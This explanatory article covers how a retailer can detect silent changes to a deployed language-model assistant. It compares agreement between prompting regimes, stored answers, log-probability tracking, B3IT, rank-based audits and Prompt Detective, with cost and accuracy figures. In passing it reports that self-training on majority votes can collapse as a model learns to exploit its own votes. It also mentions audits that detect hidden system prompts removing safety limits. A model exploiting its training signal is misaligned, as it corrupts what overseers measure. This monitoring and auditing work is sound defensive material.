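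Training a model on its own majority answers can also make it worse. Khanbayov and Kurban had models read charts drawn in several styles, then trained them on the answers that agreed across styles. Accuracy fell in all five runs. Their explanation is that when the most common answer is wrong, training rewards the model for giving it more often, and the scattered errors that would have exposed the problem disappear.

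Research on mathematical reasoning has found the same weakness. *From the Inside Out* (2026) compares training Qwen2.5-7B on its own majority answers with training it on the correct ones. Training on majority answers made the share of runs that gave the majority answer rise much faster, without a matching gain in accuracy. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), such training can help at first and then collapse as the model learns to exploit its own votes. The results of Hejabi and his co-authors are consistent with this, because their method worked worst on the datasets where Qwen's majority answers were least reliable.

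For the retailer, a sudden rise in agreement between "deployed" and "reworded" may therefore mean the provider has trained the model to be consistent. The model's decisions may be better or worse than before.

### Whether instability comes before errors

Some monitoring proposals treat unstable answers as an early warning. They assume that a model starts to give different answers to slightly different versions of a question before its error rate rises. Whether that can happen depends on how the operator uses the model. For example, a model might slowly become less likely to approve a refund request that deserves approval. If its only other answer is "deny", two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), where p is the chance of approval on each run.

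| Chance of the right answer | Disagreement between two runs | Errors if the customer gets one run | Errors if the customer gets the majority of many runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9.5% | 5% | close to 0% |
| 80% | 32% | 20% | close to 0% |
| 60% | 48% | 40% | close to 0% |
| 40% | 48% | 60% | close to 100% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 95% | close to 100% |

With majority voting, the operator gets some warning, because disagreement climbs from 9.5 to 48 per cent before the majority changes. But the retailer's assistant sends the customer the result of a single run, so its errors begin to rise at the same time as the disagreement. Disagreement is also the same in the last row as in the first, so an operator that checked only at the beginning and the end would find the assistant stable both times, even though it had gone from nearly always right to nearly always wrong.

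At temperature zero, different wordings could provide a similar warning, because a slow drift might change the answer to some wordings of a request before it changed the answer to the customer's own wording. But most of the recorded changes described earlier were sudden. When a provider replaces the weights or someone edits a system prompt, the errors can start with the next request, before any rise in instability could give a warning.

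*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested early warning directly, though within long conversations and not across updates. Three models tracked budgets, stock and similar records over 100 turns, and a program calculated the right answer at every turn. When the models could see the whole conversation, accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within twenty turns, even though the questions did not get harder. Agreement between repeated answers fell much less, and the models' written reasoning became more similar.

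Şenol's explanation is that a model may get an early figure wrong and then calculate consistently from it. For example, a stock-keeping assistant that records 30 crates when there are 40 can give the same wrong total on every run.

To count as an early warning, a signal had to raise an alarm before accuracy did in the same conversation, keep false alarms under control, and do so with more than one model. None of the tested signals met this standard reliably, and in one clear case accuracy collapsed while agreement barely changed. However, Şenol had complete data on repeated answers for only one model, GPT-4o mini, and a single conversation of 100 turns was long enough to detect only very large drops. The experiment therefore does not show whether a longer record of a deployed model would do better.

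### Labelling a sample after an alarm

The quickest way to learn whether the assistant has become worse is to have someone who knows the refund policy decide a small number of requests, including some on which the regimes agree. Suppose that in the week after an alarm the retailer runs 1,000 live requests through both the "deployed" and "bare" regimes, which agree on 800 and disagree on 200. An employee decides 50 requests drawn at random from each group, without seeing the assistant's answers or knowing which group a request came from.

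| Group | Requests | Labelled | "Deployed" wrong | Error rate | Estimated errors in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regimes disagree | 200 | 50 | 20 | 40% | 80 |
| Regimes agree | 800 | 50 | 5 | 10% | 80 |

Each group must be weighted by its share of requests, so the estimated error rate of "deployed" is 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 10 = 16 per cent. Dividing the 25 errors by the 100 labels would give 25 per cent, which is too high because disagreements make up half of the sample but only a fifth of the requests. If the employee had labelled only disagreements, the retailer might have believed its assistant was wrong 40 per cent of the time, and it would have missed half of the estimated errors.

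*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reports a similar distortion in a check of an automatic scorer. In one prompt condition, 67 per cent of the scorer's positive verdicts were correct in a sample of hard cases, compared with 96 per cent in a representative sample. The second figure is based on only 24 verdicts, so the exact gap is uncertain.

The retailer's estimate of 16 per cent has a margin of error of about 7 points. A simple random sample of 100 requests would have the same margin but would contain only about 20 disagreements, too few to learn much about what goes wrong in them. Most of the uncertainty comes from the agreeing group because it is so large. Labelling 70 agreeing requests and 30 disagreeing ones would reduce the margin slightly, to 6.6 points.

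The retailer cannot tell from an error rate of 16 per cent whether the assistant has got worse unless it knows the earlier rate. If it kept last month's requests and replies, the employee can label 100 of them in the same way. The difference between two such samples has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and the retailer would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true rise of about 14 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels.

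A second model can provide additional, cheaper labels, and a few human labels can correct for its mistakes. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests this on a small question-answering model that receives harder questions from step 200 onwards. The question-answering model's error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The method raised an alarm at about step 500 using both kinds of label, and at about step 530 using human labels alone. The gain was larger when the labelling model was more accurate, but even then human labels were still needed.

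On a fixed probe set with stored answers, only the changed answers need labels to measure a change in accuracy. If the "deployed" answer to a question is the same as before, it is still right or still wrong. Suppose the answer has changed on 60 of 400 questions. The employee labels all 60 and finds that 32 went from right to wrong, 18 went from wrong to right, and 10 were wrong both times. Accuracy on the set has fallen by 14 questions, or 3.5 points. If answers were equally likely to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6 per cent of the time, so the retailer should probably run the changed questions again before blaming the update.

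The other 40 of the 100 labels go to unchanged answers, again drawn both from requests on which the regimes agree and from requests on which they disagree. These labels cannot show a decline, but they can reveal mistakes the assistant was already making before the alarm.

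## Comparing the model with its own earlier answers instead

The retailer found the 60 changed answers on its probe set by comparing the "deployed" regime's new answers with its stored ones. This kind of comparison over time is the main alternative to tracking agreement between regimes. It is usually the better first choice because it also shows changes that the regimes share.

The simplest form is the one that *RADE* recommends, the share of requests whose outcome differs between two versions of a system:

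D = P[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here gₜ(x) is the type of outcome that version t produces for request x, so the share D doesn't count changes in content that leave the type the same. For example, D stays the same if the assistant still denies a refund but now cites the wrong part of the policy.

Random sampling affects D too. If repeated runs of "deployed" match 95 per cent of the time, an unchanged model will differ from its stored answers on about 5 per cent of questions. The retailer can remove this noise with the formula for excess disagreement, treating the old answers as one regime and the new answers as the other.

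An early comparison of this kind was a 2023 study of ChatGPT by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) reports that the study found significant changes in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between two releases several months apart, with improvements on some tasks and declines on others. The study drew attention to the problem, but it required thousands of queries and compared releases that OpenAI had openly labelled as different. A later project, DailyBench, ran a set of benchmarks on five models four times a day. According to Chauvin and colleagues, it stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

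Stored answers also contain more information than a stored agreement rate, because the retailer can calculate the rate for any past week from the saved "deployed" and "bare" replies but can't recover the replies from the rate. It can also run each question many times during the baseline period and only a few times at each later check, whereas measuring agreement between regimes requires fresh runs of both every time.

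### Comparing the spread of replies

Leshin and colleagues built their monitor, called Stability Monitor, on this idea. It sends a fixed set of prompts several times each, turns every reply into an embedding, and compares the new embeddings with a stored baseline. For each prompt it calculates the energy distance:

energy distance = 2 × E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|

X and X′ are two old replies, Y and Y′ are two new ones, and E|X − Y| is the average distance between an old reply and a new one. The two subtracted terms measure how much replies vary within each batch. If the distance between two replies is 0 for the same decision and 1 for different decisions, the energy distance is twice the excess disagreement. Stability Monitor therefore makes nearly the same calculation as the retailer, but it compares the model's new replies with its old ones and uses embeddings instead of decisions.

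The monitor adds up the distances over all prompts and applies a permutation test to the total. It pools the old and new replies to each prompt, splits them at random into two batches of the original sizes, and recalculates the total. If almost no random split gives a total as large as the real one, chance is a poor explanation for the difference. The monitor then combines the results of successive checks using e-values.

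Leshin and colleagues tested the monitor on models they hosted themselves, with a check every hour. It detected a switch to a different model family, a newer version, different serving software or a quantized copy at the next check. It took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. They define instability to include system prompt edits but list no validation test of one, so the results do not show how quickly the monitor would detect such an edit.

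Each check takes 800 requests. With 20 input and 5 output tokens per request, a check costs about 7 cents at the prices assumed for the retailer's sample plan. Adding a 3,000-token system prompt to every request would raise the cost to nearly $5, but without that prompt the test cannot detect an edit to it.

A simpler approach is to compare measurable features of the text, such as word frequencies, emotional tone and variety of vocabulary. Dima and colleagues do this with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. They could use these features to distinguish between language models, including older OpenAI models that had each written 2,000 invented reviews for them. Telling one model from another is easier than detecting a small update, but the retailer could apply the same test to the length of its stored replies at no extra cost.

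### Watching a single token

Log-probability tracking gets more information from each reply by using the probabilities behind it. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x" and request one token, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These values vary between identical requests, so the method averages them over several requests. It then measures how far each token's average has moved and uses a permutation test to check whether chance could explain the movement.

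To test the method, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models. They trained the models for 1 to 512 more steps, deleted some of the weights, or added random noise to the weights. The next table compares log-probability tracking with two alternatives. The AUC measures how well each method separates altered models from unaltered ones, and the cost is for hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1's prices.

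| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing, which compares longer replies | 0.670 | $146 |

The algebra questions did nearly as well as the log-probabilities, and the margins of error overlap. The main advantage of log-probability tracking is therefore that it is cheaper, although it was better at detecting some of the smallest changes. Most operators cannot use it, because only 23 per cent of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. Log-probability tracking can also miss a change that affects only later tokens, such as a setting that makes replies shorter.

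The yearly cost is also low because the prompt is short. If the retailer added its 3,000-token system prompt to each hourly request, the cost would rise from $0.14 to about $79 a year.

B3IT gets similar sensitivity from the reply text alone, by using prompts for which two candidates for the first token are almost tied. If the model's internal score for token A exceeds its score for token B by d, then at temperature T it picks A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d/T)). When T is 0.01 and the scores are tied, that probability is 50 per cent. A weight change that increases d to 0.05 raises it to 99.3 per cent. If d had started at 1, the model would have picked A almost every time both before and after the change.

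Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, describe how to find and use such prompts:

1. Send many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero, and keep those that produce more than one first token.
2. Run each of five such prompts 50 times and store how often each token appears.
3. At every later check, run each prompt three times and compare the tokens with the stored frequencies.

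Five prompts are much better than one. If two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model will give the same token three times in a row a quarter of the time, which looks like a change. The chance that this happens on all five prompts is about one in a thousand.

B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 on altered versions of nine small models, at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks. Model equality testing reached 0.61 at the same cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. The researchers found tied prompts on 78 per cent of 131 commercial endpoints, although some of those endpoints needed extra reasoning tokens for every request. Tied prompts rarely carry over from one model to another.

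A B3IT check sends only 15 requests, so a fault that affects only some requests is harder to detect. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks. At that rate, an average of two or three requests in a check would have been affected, probably too few to stand out.

Both methods detect changes that may not matter to the retailer. A new chip or one further step of training can shift the first token after "x" without changing any refund decisions. The retailer should treat an alarm from either method as a reason to run the full probe set.

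### How often commercial endpoints changed

Chauvin and colleagues used log-probability tracking on 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers, sending each a request every hour for more than four months. They counted 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. To avoid false alarms, they counted a change only if the difference between two neighbouring 24-hour windows was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also large in absolute terms.

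Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and which many companies host. The researchers found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, tracked for a combined 6.9 years. At the overall rate, they would have expected about six. The monitored endpoints were APIs, so these results don't cover ChatGPT itself.

Nobody has confirmed these 37 changes, so some could be false alarms. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The strict threshold probably also missed smaller changes.

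B3IT's live test was shorter. It checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight, or about 2.4 per endpoint per year. The two studies used different endpoints and thresholds, so their rates are not directly comparable. One of the eight changes came from the hosting company Together AI, which on 29 January redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a newer model with twice as many parameters and recorded the switch in its public changelog. The model name in customers' requests stayed the same.

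### Comparing with a trusted copy

An operator cannot tell from stored answers whether a model was already wrong when the baseline began. For an open-weight model, the operator can check by running a trusted copy and comparing its replies with the provider's. Model equality testing makes this comparison using several replies to each prompt, and measures the difference between the two batches by counting the positions where their characters differ.

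*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one reply from the provider per prompt. A local copy of the model answers the same prompt 100 times, and the test scores each reply by how high its tokens stand in the local copy's list of likely tokens. If the provider's reply scores higher than 37 of the 100 local replies, its rank is 0.37. If the provider is running the same model as the local copy, every rank between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The test collects ranks from 100 prompts and checks whether they are spread evenly.

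Zhu and colleagues tested this on three open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. They varied the share of requests that a dishonest provider answers with an altered model, from 0 to 100 per cent, and averaged the detection rate over that range. A test that only raised false alarms would score about 0.05.

| Alteration | Rank-based test | Model equality testing |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit quantization | 0.05–0.13 | 0.04–0.16 |
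| 4-bit quantization | 0.39–0.64 | 0.21–0.63 |
| Hidden system prompt that removes safety limits (two models) | 0.86–0.90 | 0.75–0.82 |

Both tests detected the hidden prompts reliably but were close to useless for detecting 8-bit quantization. Stability Monitor did detect an 8-bit copy at the next check, but on a different model, with eight times as many requests and no mixing of models.

The tests disagreed about one real provider. Model equality testing flagged Mistral-7B on Hugging Face's service in every trial, while the rank-based test flagged it in 19 per cent. They disagreed because the service left out a space at the start of each reply, which shifted every character by one position. Once the researchers restored the space, model equality testing flagged the service in 21 per cent of trials. The retailer's matching rule for free text could fail in the same way.

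Neither test works for a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra, because customers can't run a copy. If a customer buys access through a reseller, the official API can serve as the trusted copy. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares how often each service picks each option from short lists of letters, numbers or colours. An audit uses five such questions and 250 requests to the reseller. With the official API's answers stored in advance, it cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for four models. The method had high detection rates when one of 16 models replaced another.

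A change of settings sometimes triggered the alarm even when the correct model was running. An auditor looking for swapped models would consider this a false alarm, but a retailer that wants to know about any silent change would consider it a success, although the retailer would still have to find the cause.

### Detecting an edited system prompt

Levin and colleagues published Prompt Detective in 2025 to test whether someone had copied a company's system prompt. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, use it to compare a model's replies before and after a possible edit. They ask the model a few open-ended questions several times each, average the embeddings of the old replies and of the new replies, and measure the cosine similarity between the two averages. A permutation test then shuffles the old and new replies to each question and counts how often the resulting similarity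 is as low as the one observed.

Kröger and Barkett simulated the edits by giving models a neutral prompt and then one with an added religious belief or belief in a conspiracy theory. They ran a similar experiment with a real Grok 4 system prompt. Across seven combinations of experiment and model, the test detected 444 of 454 edits and raised 5 false alarms in 196 comparisons without an edit. It missed only one of the 186 conspiracy edits, even though the prompts included an instruction not to mention the belief and the questions covered general politics.

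The retailer should expect worse results for ordinary edits. A new belief can affect the answer to every question about politics or religion, but a new rule about lost parcels affects only requests about them. The test averages over all questions, so it could miss such a rule unless the retailer runs it separately for each topic, as with the agreement rate.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied the original problem of copied prompts in *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* They measured whether a paraphrased copy of a prompt produced replies closer to the original's than an unrelated prompt did. On MNLI, which asks for short, structured answers about whether one sentence implies another, the AUC for Claude was 0.978. Adding one sentence to the copy asking for a formal academic tone lowered the AUC to 0.547, barely better than guessing. The same sentence had almost no effect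 on results for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

Comparing embeddings over time would probably still detect the added sentence, because after the edit the copy's replies resembled the original's hardly more than an unrelated prompt's replies did. But the embeddings could not distinguish a change of tone from a change in the task, so the retailer should compare extracted decisions as well. If the embeddings have moved but the decisions have not, the edit probably affected only the style.

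The choice of questions also affects how well the test works. The prompt explained 43 per cent of the variation in output similarity on school mathematics problems but only 2 per cent on MMLU, where most questions have one standard answer whatever the prompt. Chen and colleagues improved their test by choosing questions on which the original and unrelated prompts produced the most different replies. On MMLU questions held back for testing, this raised the AUC from 0.878 to 0.980.

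The retailer can similarly compare "deployed" with "bare" to choose probes. Requests on which the two regimes regularly produce different decisions are likely to depend on the system prompt or the tool, so they are good probes for detecting edits to either. The retailer can use them even if it then monitors only "deployed" against its own earlier answers.

### Disagreement among predictive models

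D3M, a monitoring method for predictive models, also uses disagreement, but for a different purpose. Suppose a hospital has trained a model to predict which patients will need intensive care. Many other models would fit the same training data about as well. They should mostly agree on patients like those in the training data, because that data constrains their answers. If they disagree much more on this month's patients, the training data no longer determines the prediction, and the hospital's model may have become unreliable.

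In D3M, as in the research on image classifiers, the model stays fixed and the data change, which is the reverse of a silent change. The disagreeing models in D3M also have different parameters, so they can give different answers where the training data don't determine the answer, whereas prompting regimes share all their weights. The evidence that D3M works therefore doesn't show that agreement between prompts is a useful signal of a silent change. The retailer could train several small classifiers on past refund decisions and use their disagreement to find unfamiliar kinds of request, but this would not detect an update to the language model.

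### When a second regime is worth running

The table compares the main checks. Costs for the retailer's own probe set use the prices in the sample plan, with 200 questions and one run per regime.

| Check | What it can detect | What it needs | Cost | Information about the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of changed decisions | Any change that alters decisions on the probe set | Earlier decisions | About $2.80 a check | Which requests changed |
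| Stability Monitor | Shifts in short replies | Earlier embeddings | 800 short requests a check | None |
| Log-probability tracking | Very small changes to weights or serving | Earlier log-probabilities | $0.14 a year, hourly | None |
| B3IT | Small changes to weights or serving | Earlier first tokens on tied prompts | About $0.50 to $2.20 a year, hourly | None |
| Rank-based test, model equality testing | Differences from the published model | A trusted copy, but no earlier answers | About 100 requests a check, plus running the copy | None |
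| Prompt Detective | Edits that shift the average reply | Earlier embeddings | Several runs of a few questions | Points to the prompt only if the rest is known to be fixed |
| Agreement between regimes | Changes that affect the regimes unequally | Earlier agreement rates | About $4.20 a check | Whether the regimes share the changed part |

For a fixed probe set, agreement between regimes is a poor replacement for stored answers. It costs more and misses changes that affect both regimes in the same way. It can help identify the cause of a change, but so can stored answers if the retailer keeps them for both regimes, because the retailer can then see which regime's decisions have changed.

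The agreement rate is more useful for live requests, which have no earlier answers. The retailer could instead send each new question to an older snapshot of the model, if the provider still offers one. That would test a new version more directly, but it would not detect a change in serving software that both snapshots share.

Privacy rules may also prevent the retailer from keeping customers' messages and the replies. In that case, it can record the daily agreement rate and delete the text. It still needs a history of rates, because a single figure of 88 per cent does not show whether anything has changed. It does not need a history for two regimes that should be equivalent, such as the same prompt sent through two routes to the same model. If they clearly disagree more than expected, that is informative on the first day, though the routes may always have differed.

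Comparing regimes on the same day also cancels out some changes unrelated to the model. If a test order passes the 30-day limit, both regimes should switch from "approve" to "deny". The comparison over time would show a change, but the agreement rate would stay the same.

A retailer that already runs both regimes on its probe set every week can calculate the agreement rate from the same replies, without paying for more requests. It should look first at how each regime has changed since the baseline, and use the agreement rate to check for disturbances like the ageing order. Any money left for extra requests is better spent running a sample of live requests through "bare".
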